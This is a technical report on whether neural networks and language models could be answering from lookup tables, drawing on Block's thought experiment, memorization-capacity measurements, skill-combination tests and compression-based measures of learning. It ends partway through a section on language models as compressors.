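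The lack of a sharp line is weak evidence, since many differences, such as the one between bald and not bald, have none. The conversion also changes how facts are stored. The original model stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place and uses it whenever the conversation calls for it, whereas the finished table contains "Herb" in a vast number of separate replies. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in storing things once and using them in many ways can say that understanding fades as the copies multiply.

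One of McDermott's own rules creates another difficulty. He disqualifies any table written by actors who imagine every possible conversation, because talking to it would really be talking to the actors after a delay. He defends this rule with another gradual series, which starts with an actor who answers the judge directly and so is plainly not a machine taking the test. He argues that it makes no difference if a crowd of actors prepares answers one message ahead, then two, and so on up to the whole hour. But in the second step of the conversion, Aunt Bertha's model works out its reply to every possible message in advance. If the model thinks when it runs, it has done the thinking beforehand, just as the actors did. This parallel holds even if the conversion itself is mindless, as McDermott says it is. By his own reasoning, the finished table seems to pass on the model's thoughts without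 having any.

McDermott shows that size alone is not decisive. A table made from a model of a mind could have as many entries as one that came together by chance, so no one could tell them apart by counting entries.

### Behavior, processing and consciousness

Block and McDermott both take the table's conversation to be as good as a person's. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not because of its internal processes. On this view, Block's example supports a version of behaviorism. Ben-Yami agrees with Ludwig Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

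To decide between the two views, we need to know how the table's behavior falls short. Block discusses some possibilities. The table can't comment on this week's news, but he replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. It fails when the test outlasts its stored conversations, but people also die or run out of memory. McDermott adds that a table with one reply per position would give the same answers to two judges who made the same remarks, and the judges could discover this by comparing notes. But any program would do this if someone reset it between tests. None of these differences seems to explain why the table strikes people as mindless during the hour when it works perfectly. They are more useful for detecting a table, since a judge can expose one without looking inside by extending or repeating the test.

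Lookup tables also appear in the debate about consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) starts from the idea that scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions, which are based on a system's internal workings, with what they infer from the system's behavior. He then considers replacing a language model with a table that gives the same replies. If the theory predicts that only the model is conscious, its prediction changes while the behavioral evidence stays the same, and Hoel treats this mismatch as refuting the theory. If the prediction is the same for both, it depends on behavior alone, so no observation could contradict the theory and Hoel rejects it as trivial. He applies the same reasoning to compression, since a wide network and a narrower one can give identical replies. He thinks humans may escape the argument because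 they learn continually, which no fixed table does. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta replies that a table for Pythia-12B, a fairly small language model, would need about 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, so nobody could build it and there would be no behavior from which to infer anything. Hoel answered in a comment that a refutation need not use a system that can be physically built, and that other systems could take the table's place. But his argument also requires the table's replies to remain good evidence of consciousness after we learn that they come from a table, which people who share Block's intuition would deny.

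### Independent outputs per bit

The physicist Kang-Sin Choi sets consciousness aside and tries to measure the difference between a table and a general method. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C(S) is the length in bits of the program and data that make up the system S. N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help shorten the description of the other. This condition is meant to exclude devices such as pseudo-random number generators, in which each output determines the next. Taking the logarithm lets the contributions of unrelated subjects add up.

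Choi says a system "knows" a domain if the number of independent outputs grows without limit while C stays fixed, so that I goes to infinity. If C has to grow with the number of outputs, the system is memorizing. Choi reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to construct or change a method, which the measure does not cover. So even if the measure works perfectly, it can't show that a compact program understands in this sense.

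Multiplication tables illustrate the measure. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits, and log₂ 100 is about 6.6, so the density is about 6.6/700, or roughly 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits each, which gives about 0.0001 (Choi allows only 7 bits per entry and prints 0.00005). In general, a table for n-digit numbers has 10²ⁿ entries of about 6.6n bits each. The logarithm of the number of entries is also about 6.6n, so the 6.6n factors cancel and the density is about 1/10²ⁿ. Choi uses the same method to find a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a version of Block's machine that covers 100-word conversations.

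The written method for multiplication takes 800 bits in total for the single-digit table and about 100 bits of instructions. This length stays fixed while log₂ N grows as 6.6n, so the method's density is 6.6n/800.

An adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers of a fixed width. An n-bit adder accepts 2²ⁿ pairs of numbers, so log₂ N is 2n. A simple design uses five gates for each bit position, or 5n gates in total. Choi gives a single gate about 4 bits of structure, so the circuit takes about 20n bits if we ignore the wiring, and its density is about 2n/20n, or 0.1, at every width.

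| Size of the numbers, n (bits for the adder, decimal digits otherwise) | Multiplication table | Adder circuit | Multiplication algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1 | 8.3 |

The trend matters more than any single value. For one-digit numbers, the table scores slightly higher than the algorithm because the algorithm contains the same table plus instructions.

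Choi's figures for arithmetic use the number of input pairs as N, which is supposed to be the number of outputs. The 100 single-digit problems have only 37 different answers, and the 2²ⁿ pairs of n-bit numbers have only about 2ⁿ⁺¹ different sums. Counting answers would halve the adder's density at large widths but not change any of the trends.

A more serious difficulty is that Choi has to measure C by counting the bits the system actually stores. If C were the length of the shortest possible description, a multiplication table would score almost as well as the algorithm, because a short program can print the whole table. Measuring C therefore requires some knowledge of the system's internals, and two machines that give identical answers can have very different densities.

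The definition also leaves out correctness. A program that repeats its input is extremely short and has an unlimited number of independent outputs, so its density goes to infinity. The heuristic that adds in two-digit blocks without carrying between them also has a density that goes to infinity, although it gets most long sums wrong. Choi accepts that a system can generalize powerfully and still be wrong, and judges correctness separately for each domain. In this report's terms, a system can have high density and very little competence.

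### Does an adder know addition?

Choi concludes that an n-bit adder computes sums but does not know addition, because adding longer numbers takes more hardware. The argument has some merit, since a 32-bit adder working alone cannot add 33-bit numbers. Levesque gave the same reason for denying that a pure table has general competence.

An adder calculates sums instead of storing them as a table does. The simple design has one small circuit for each bit position, which adds two bits and a carry and passes the new carry to the next position. This is the carrying rule that children learn, in binary form. A program applies the rule repeatedly, while the adder uses space for a separate copy of it at each position.

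Choi compares the distinction to one in complexity theory, between a single program that handles inputs of every length and a separate circuit for each length. The comparison does not quite fit the adder, because ordinary adders form what theorists call a uniform family, in which one program can efficiently produce the circuit for any length. The design of an adder is therefore as general as the written method, even though each finished circuit has a fixed width.

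The verdict also depends on what we count as part of the system. Choi describes a man who can add only single digits with a carry but has a scratchpad. By repeating this operation, he can multiply numbers of any length, and Choi says he knows multiplication. The scratchpad does not count toward C, and Choi also places the repetition outside the man. If we give the adder the same help, five gates can add numbers of any length, one position at a time, with paper or computer memory holding the digits and the carry. The density of these same gates then goes to infinity.

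It is reasonable to say that an adder alone has limited competence, and to want a measure that reflects this limit. Calling the limit a lack of knowledge is less helpful, because it puts a circuit that carries out the right procedure in the same category as a table of sums.

### Unlimited inputs and finite networks

Choi lists language models among the systems that know their domains. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the number of tokens it generates, which Choi takes as n, can keep growing.

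This account leaves out the limits of real models. julianrdcosta gives the figures for Pythia-12B. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, which is the most it can process at once, so it can receive only about 50,688²⁰⁴⁸, or 10⁹⁶³⁶, different full-length inputs. If it always chooses the most probable next token, it has at most that many different continuations, so log₂ N can't rise much above 32,000. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits, so its density can't exceed about one ten-millionth. On a strict reading of the definition, Pythia-12B fails for the same reason as a 32-bit adder.

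Choi calls the infinite limit a convenient idealization and offers a practical test. An examiner chooses a problem too large for the system to have memorized, then checks whether each step follows from the previous one by a short, regular rule. For multiplication, the examiner can ask for the product of two very long numbers. The test is harder to apply to a request to explain quantum entanglement, since nobody knows in advance how many tokens a good explanation needs. Choi says the examiner can check afterwards whether each token followed properly and whether the model stopped in a suitable place. The test then depends heavily on the examiner's ability to recognize a rule. Success at one large size also doesn't guarantee success at every larger size, because a heuristic might work for fifty-digit numbers and fail for sixty-digit ones.

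People have finite memories too, and Block considered a similar idealization for them. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that our language mechanisms could handle sentences of any length if distraction, limited memory and death did not interfere. Block agrees that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this sense and that his table does not. But this claim requires separating the language mechanism from the memory it uses, and he warns that the two may be inseparable in the brain. To apply Choi's criterion to Pythia-12B, we would likewise have to treat its context window as an outside limit, like a shortage of paper. That is fair only if the same parameters would still produce correct answers with a longer window, and the ratio of outputs to bits doesn't show whether they would.

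## How much a neural network can store

To tell whether a real model could be answering from a table, we need to compare the table's size with the amount of data the model can hold. The size of the model's file is an upper limit. Each parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bits. In practice, networks store much less than this because training is an inefficient way to write data into a file. Researchers have measured how much networks can store by training them on data with no pattern, which a network can fit only by storing it.

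### Random labels

The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a first estimate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and recording one of ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so a network that fits the random labels perfectly must store at least 166,000 bits. One of the networks had 1.65 million parameters, so this is only a tenth of a bit per parameter. But that network stored every label it was given, so its limit could have been much higher. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* also reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, matched 95.2 percent of a million random labels from 1,000 categories, or nearly ten million bits. The paper also proves that for n inputs, each described by d numbers, a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can match any set of labels.

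A lack of room to store the training images does not explain why networks do well on new ones, though this was a natural explanation before these results. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a network that could represent only simple patterns would have made many errors on the random training labels, and these networks made almost none. The same design generalizes well when the labels are genuine, so room for a lookup table is weak evidence that a network contains one.

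### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most a language model can store. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704. Because the strings are independent, a model needs at least 704 bits on average to encode one it has never seen.

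A model's predictions can be used to compress text, and a string to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose a 64-token string takes 704 bits without the model, and the trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The string then takes only 64 bits, so the model must store the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the training strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger training sets. The total rose and then leveled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity.

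For models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was close to 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space did not store training data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may miss parameter settings that would store more.

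Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter. With a sixteenth as much training, the same model stored only 3.04. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of new parameters trained on top of a fixed model, and these held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only about 0.8 in small networks built for modular arithmetic. A working language model probably has even less free space, because structured knowledge crowds out random facts, according to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026). Assuming 3.6 bits per parameter therefore favors the hypothesis that a model is using a table, since it allows more room for the table than the model probably has.

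### What happens when the text no longer fits

Real text has patterns, so a model can predict a passage well without having stored it. Morris and colleagues therefore divide a model's information about its training data into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization is information about the particular dataset. To separate them, they use a reference model that stands for the general pattern. If H is the length of the shortest description, x is a passage, θ is the reference model and θ̂ is the model under study, then

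unintended memorization = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the passage given the reference model, and the second is the number needed given both models. No program can calculate shortest descriptions in general, so Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from the probabilities that the models give to the passage. Suppose a passage takes 704 bits without any model, 250 with the reference model and 200 with the model under study. The model under study saves 504 bits, of which 50 count as unintended memorization and 454 as generalization.

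The division depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more text. If the larger model missed a general rule that the smaller one learned, the method would count that rule as memorization.

Morris and colleagues then trained models of several sizes on web text, cut into passages of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. On small datasets, the models stored a great deal about individual passages. As the datasets grew past the models' capacity, unintended memorization fell. Error on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity, then dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. They suggest that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads it to generalize. This is one theory, and the experiment shows only that unintended memorization and error on new text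 start to fall at about the same point.

Models trained on the smallest datasets completed every training passage verbatim when given its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from generalization.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this model can hold 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be nearly 200 times too large to fit. These figures are averages, so a model could still recall long passages of a few works verbatim. A novel that appears many times in the training data can take up far more than its share of the model's capacity, which may be why commercial models can reproduce long stretches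 of *Harry Potter*.

### Two addition tables

A table of the sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Each sum is between 0 and 1,998 and takes about 11 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fit in a network with about 3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The same table for numbers of up to ten digits would need about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, over 100 billion times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model.

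| Digits in each number | Bits in the table | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76,000 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 11 million | 3 million |
| 4 | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 49 billion |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |

The 8-billion-parameter model could hold the four-digit table in about a twentieth of its capacity, but the five-digit table is six times too large. This boundary is approximate. Leaving out repeats such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 would halve the tables, and a high enough estimate of capacity would make the five-digit table fit. Neither change would make the ten-digit table fit. Even if all 32 bits of each parameter held part of the table, the model would be 13 billion times too small.

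The training data imposes a separate limit, because a model can't have stored a sum that it neither saw nor worked out. If each of the 15 trillion training tokens had been a different ten-digit sum, the data would have covered less than one six-millionth of the table. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers without outside tools therefore isn't looking up whole sums. Reliable answers on three-digit sums don't settle whether a model is looking them up.

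Tan and colleagues show that a network with enough capacity to store a table of answers does not necessarily store one. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. The underlying model could already do 77 percent of such sums, and the adapter raised this to about 95 percent on sums outside the training set. To estimate how much the adapter had stored about the training sums, they measured how much better it predicted the answers to those sums than to new ones, then subtracted the same difference in adapters trained on other additions. The result was about 193 bits, while a list of the 2,000 answers would take about 22,000 bits. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers without showing them, reached 94 percent and stored about 57 bits. The measurement covers only what the adapter added, so the underlying model may have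 stored many sums during its original training.

### Combinations of skills

Conversation has no list of questions like the pairs of numbers in an addition table, but Arora and Goyal (2023) make a similar count in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* by treating a text as a combination of skills. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To understand the sentence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", follow the word "because" and know something about councilmen and demonstrations.

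The number of possible skill combinations grows as a power of the number of skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, while 15 trillion tokens make only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent on even 10 percent of the combinations must handle some that did not appear in its training data. These totals overstate the margin, because a passage that needs ten skills contains 210 sets of four. If every passage needed ten skills and no set appeared twice, the training text could cover about 7.5 percent of the sets.

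This count doesn't show that any model has such broad competence, but Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that it will appear as models grow. If a model has a certain level of competence on single skills, a model ten times larger should reach that level on pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger should reach it on sets of four. The prediction assumes that texts combine skills at random and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text. Real texts are less random, since a legal contract and a love poem draw on quite different skills.

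Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the count into a test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each question, a model gets k skills and a topic, all chosen at random, and must write a short text on the topic that uses every skill. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to use two or more skills. Given dueling and four skills, including everyday physics, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote of a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The researchers also took the test themselves with four skills and needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

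To estimate how many of a model's successes could be recall, Yu and colleagues counted how often the skills and topics appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. Let p_s be the average share of passages that use a given skill, p_t the average share on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the collection. If skills appear independently of one another, the expected number of passages that contain a particular set of k skills and a particular topic is at most

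p_sᵏ · p_t · L.

Their upper estimates were p_s = 0.0144, p_t = 0.0022 and L = 5 × 10¹⁰. For five skills this gives about 0.07, so the collection covers at most 7 percent of the possible combinations. If a model succeeds on a larger share than that, some of its successes must be new. Yu and colleagues wanted more than a third of them to be new, which requires

α_k > (3/2) · p_sᵏ · p_t · L,

where α_k is the share of combinations on which the model gets full marks. The scores below come from their strictest version, which leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name. GPT-4 was also the grader.

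| Skills combined | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-3.5 Turbo, full marks | Expected training passages per combination, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 66% | 4% | 330 |
| 4 | 48% | 0% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 12% | 0% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 8% | not tested | 0.001 |

The training text could contain every combination of up to four skills, so even GPT-4's high scores at those sizes don't rule out recall. With five skills, at least two fifths of GPT-4's successes must use combinations that are not in the training text, and with six, almost all of them must. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no successes at the sizes where success would have been evidence against recall.

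The result for five skills is fragile. The threshold is a little over 10 percent, and Yu and colleagues graded at most 100 combinations of each size, so one or two fewer successes would have put GPT-4 below the threshold. They also counted a combination as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks.

With six skills the margin is about fifty times, but this assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If each skill after the first were 2.2 times as likely in a passage that already contained the earlier ones, six-skill passages would be about fifty times as common as they estimated. That doesn't seem far-fetched for rhetorical devices, which writers often use together. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not published.

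Later experiments have varied which skills a model learns together. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small Llama model two kinds of logical argument separately, by adding a new token for each. The model could then use both in one text, although the added training had never paired them and its original training may have. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found more limited combination among skills that operate on digits. Training a skill alongside other learned skills mainly helped it combine with those same skills, though one learned skill also combined with an addition skill it had not been trained with.

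In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), the recent large models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only a few points lower on a skill when it was part of a longer task that required several skills, while smaller models' scores fell further. These scores are much better evidence of competence than GPT-4's 8 percent, but ruling out recall would also require an estimate of how often the same combinations occur in the training data.

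### What is left when a table is ruled out

A system too small to hold a complete table may still have no algorithm for the whole domain. Block described one alternative in 1981. His original machine never makes a mistake, but people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, and some might spend the whole test complaining about it. Block suggested that a machine might match most people with just "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA. For example, ELIZA could save a remark containing the word "my" and, if the user later typed something with no keyword, ask whether it had anything to do with that remark.

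Nobody has built a hybrid of this kind that can pass a demanding test, and its size is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many tricks it would need. But we can work out an example for addition. The heuristic that adds numbers in two-digit blocks without carrying is right on about 6 percent of ten-digit sums. We can improve it with a crude carrying rule that adds 1 to a block if the two numbers in the block to its right come to 100 or more. The rule ignores any carry that the right-hand block itself receives, so it goes wrong only when that block comes to exactly 99 and a carry arrives from further right. The improved heuristic gets about 98 percent of random ten-digit sums right, and its table of two-digit sums would fit in about 21,000 parameters. But it fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1, and its accuracy on random numbers falls as they get longer. A judge who saw only the 98 percent score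 and the size of the network could correctly rule out a table of ten-digit sums, but would be wrong to infer that the network uses the school method.

A network might also answer by interpolation, using stored cases that resemble the new one. How well this works depends on how exact the answer has to be. If the 8-billion-parameter model used its whole capacity for ten-digit sums, it could store about 850 million of them. Copying the answer to the nearest stored sum would usually get about the first four digits right and the rest wrong. In conversation, a stored reply to a slightly different remark is often good enough.

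In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman considers whether a language model is a lookup table that training writes into its parameters. One possible source of this view is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman points out that this description may cover only the task of producing likely text, not the method a model uses to do it.

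Yetman argues against the lookup-table view by citing an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on millions of move lists from the board game Othello. The network received no rules and no description of the board, but 99.99 percent of the moves it produced were legal. They then trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. It still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time when tested on ordinary games. A table of complete move lists would have lacked entries for many of these positions.

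Yetman's other example comes from Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed a language model sixty color codes with their names and asked it to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. They then changed all the pairings between codes and names but kept the relations between the colors, so that pairings stored from the training text would not help. The model scored 36 percent, compared with 13 percent when they shuffled the pairings at random. It was clearly using the relations between colors, but its method failed on most questions, so this is poor evidence of a general algorithm.

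Some writers have replied that language models are looser tables, which group similar inputs and give them similar outputs. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that has stored the French for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it outputs the same translation, *chaton*, because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman thinks this reply concedes that models have internal representations, since the translator represents the features it uses to compare inputs. That is a fair answer to someone who denies that models represent anything, but it doesn't show that the translator has a general method, because matching letters would also lead it to confuse unrelated words with similar spellings.

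Yetman concludes only that language models don't always use lookup tables, though they sometimes do, as people do when they learn something by rote. Success on new cases doesn't show what the models use instead. Yetman imagines a driver called Maha who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, but she might also get there by taking every right turn, if the streets happen to be laid out that way. Yetman also cites a real case, in which the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It often relied on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did well on common tests, where the rule usually gives the right answer, and badly on a test designed so that the rule would give wrong answers.

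For this reason, Yetman recommends looking inside the network. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network, to read a particular fact from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the model's answers change to match.

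## Compression as a measure of what was learned

A large network may have learned a rule that would fit on a page, so its size is a poor guide to what it has learned. Some researchers instead measure learning by compression, which is how few bits they need to write down the data with the model's help.

### Prediction and code length

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by counting −log₂ p bits for a string to which a model gives probability p. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how arithmetic coding encodes a string in almost exactly this many bits. The sender and the receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then divides the actual first token's piece among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on.

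If three tokens in a row have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final piece is 1/64 wide, and at most seven binary digits identify it. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the tokens. The compressed length of a text is therefore the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, plus one or two bits. Training a language model to predict the next token reduces this sum, called the loss, so a model that predicts a text better also compresses it better.

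### Charging for the model

The receiver can't decode the data without the model, so a fair measure has to include the bits needed to describe the model. The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the two languages. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, while almost every random string has a complexity close to its own length.

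In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proves that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If such a program existed, we could use it in another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. This second program would be shorter than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

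In practice, researchers use a two-part code. They add the number of bits needed to write down a model H to the number needed to write down the data x with the model's help:

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help. Suppose a sender has to transmit the answers to randomly chosen sums of two four-digit numbers, and the receiver already has the questions. Each answer lies between 0 and 19,998, so it takes about 14.3 bits to write out. Suppose also that a program for the carrying rule takes 3,000 bits. A program that adds in two-digit blocks without carrying between them might take 2,900. It misses a carry in about half of the sums, so the sender needs about one extra bit per sum to tell the receiver whether to add the missing 100.

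| Number of sums | List of answers | Heuristic with corrections | Carrying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,430 bits | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 14,300 bits | 3,900 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 143,000 bits | 12,900 bits | 3,000 bits |

The list is the shortest description for up to about 210 sums, and the rule is the shortest beyond that. At 100 sums the heuristic takes as many bits as the rule, but it needs more corrections as the data grow. If ten of 1,000 answers contained misprints, the shortest description would be the rule plus about 220 bits to record where the misprints are and what they contain. A good description can therefore combine a rule with some memorized exceptions.

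The number of bits needed to write out all of a neural network's parameters can greatly overstate how much it learned. Prequential coding instead sends what the receiver needs to repeat the training. The sender starts with an untrained network, encodes the first item using its predictions, trains the network on that item, and then encodes the next. The receiver decodes each item and repeats the same training, so both end up with the same network. The total message length is the sum of the losses on each item, measured before training on it, plus the length of a short training program.

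In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much information a trained network contains by adding up the bits needed to encode each item as the network trains, then subtracting the bits the finished network would need for the same data. If five successive items take 11, 6, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the total is 24. The finished network would need about 2 bits for each, or 10 in all, so it has absorbed about 14 bits. On random data, the number of bits per item never falls, so the estimate is zero. Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic. A more rigorous version, which trains a second network on text generated by the first, usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

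### The Occam bound

A short program that fits the training data is also likely to do well on new data. Suppose a learner finds a program of b bits that gets all m training examples right. We want to be confident, with probability at least 1 − δ, that its error rate on new examples is at most ε. A standard result in learning theory, the Occam bound, gives a sufficient number of examples:

m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

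The proof bounds the probability that a bad program passes by luck. A bad program, meaning one with an error rate above ε, gets all m random examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so the probability that at least one bad program passes is below 2ᵇ · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε. With b = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the numerator is 693 + 4.6, so about 70,000 examples are enough.

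A list of answers can never meet this condition. In the example above, a list of m answers takes 14.3m bits, so the bound requires at least 9.9m/ε examples, which is always more than m. The carrying rule takes 3,000 bits for any number of sums, so about 208,000 examples are enough.

The bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient but not necessary, so a long program may still generalize from fewer. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter language model is a program of 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, for which the formula gives almost nine trillion examples. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and that the program gets every one right, and neither is true of a language model and its training text. Other bounds relax these conditions. Finzi and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy in a framework called PAC-Bayes. Dziugaite and Roy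 measure a dataset's complexity by the size of the smallest reference model that performs nearly as well as possible, and link this complexity to the rate at which larger models improve.

Like a held-out test, the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. For example, a program that adds numbers of up to four digits correctly and prints 0 for anything longer takes only a few more bits than a program that applies the carrying rule to numbers of any length. If the training sums all use four-digit numbers, the bound is nearly the same for both programs, even though the first gets almost every longer sum wrong.

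### Compression as a test of intelligence

In the late 1990s, two proposals made compression part of a test for machine intelligence. The first, mentioned earlier, was Dowe and Hájek's requirement in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997) that a machine taking the Turing test must compress its information. Legg and Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this requirement rules out lookup tables. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the proposal implies that if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one is more intelligent.

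This consequence seems too strong, because a file compressor can shorten a program without making it more intelligent. The requirement is more convincing as a way to exclude tables than to rank the remaining programs. Dowe and Hájek called the 1998 version of their proposal "non-behavioural", which is consistent with Block's reply to such amendments.

Mahoney proposed in 1999 to replace the Turing test with text compression, which gives a score instead of a pass or fail. In the *Rationale*, he argues that perfect compression of text would be equivalent to passing the test. Suppose a machine could calculate the probability that a person would write any given string. For a question q and a possible answer a, it could calculate

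P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

which is the probability that a person asked q would answer a. If the machine chose its answers with these probabilities, a judge could not distinguish them from a person's.

One objection to measuring learning by compression is that people use language well but compress text poorly. Mahoney replies that compression requires the sender and the receiver to calculate exactly the same probabilities, which no two people could do but computers can, because they are deterministic.

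Mahoney's benchmark uses a gigabyte of English Wikipedia, and the Hutter Prize, founded in 2006, pays for improvements in compressing the same kind of text. Both add the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. Otherwise a contestant could store the whole text in the decompressor, in effect a lookup table with one entry, and send nothing else. Mahoney also decided against a much larger collection, because a program could then score a sentence by how often it had appeared, without rules of grammar or meaning.

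The argument applies to a machine that has the right probabilities for every string, including strange questions nobody has asked. Actual compressors only do better or worse on average over a particular text. Legg and Hutter report the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose artificial intelligence.

### Language models as compressors

Large language models are by far the most effective text compressors, according to *Know Your Limits* (2025). Delétang and colleagues measured how well such models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches and recorded speech, given to the models in 2,048-byte pieces. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Chinchilla is a family of language models from Google DeepMind. gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary file compressors, which compressed each file whole.

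| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(For the largest model, the paper's abstract gives 43.4 for images and 16.4 for speech.)

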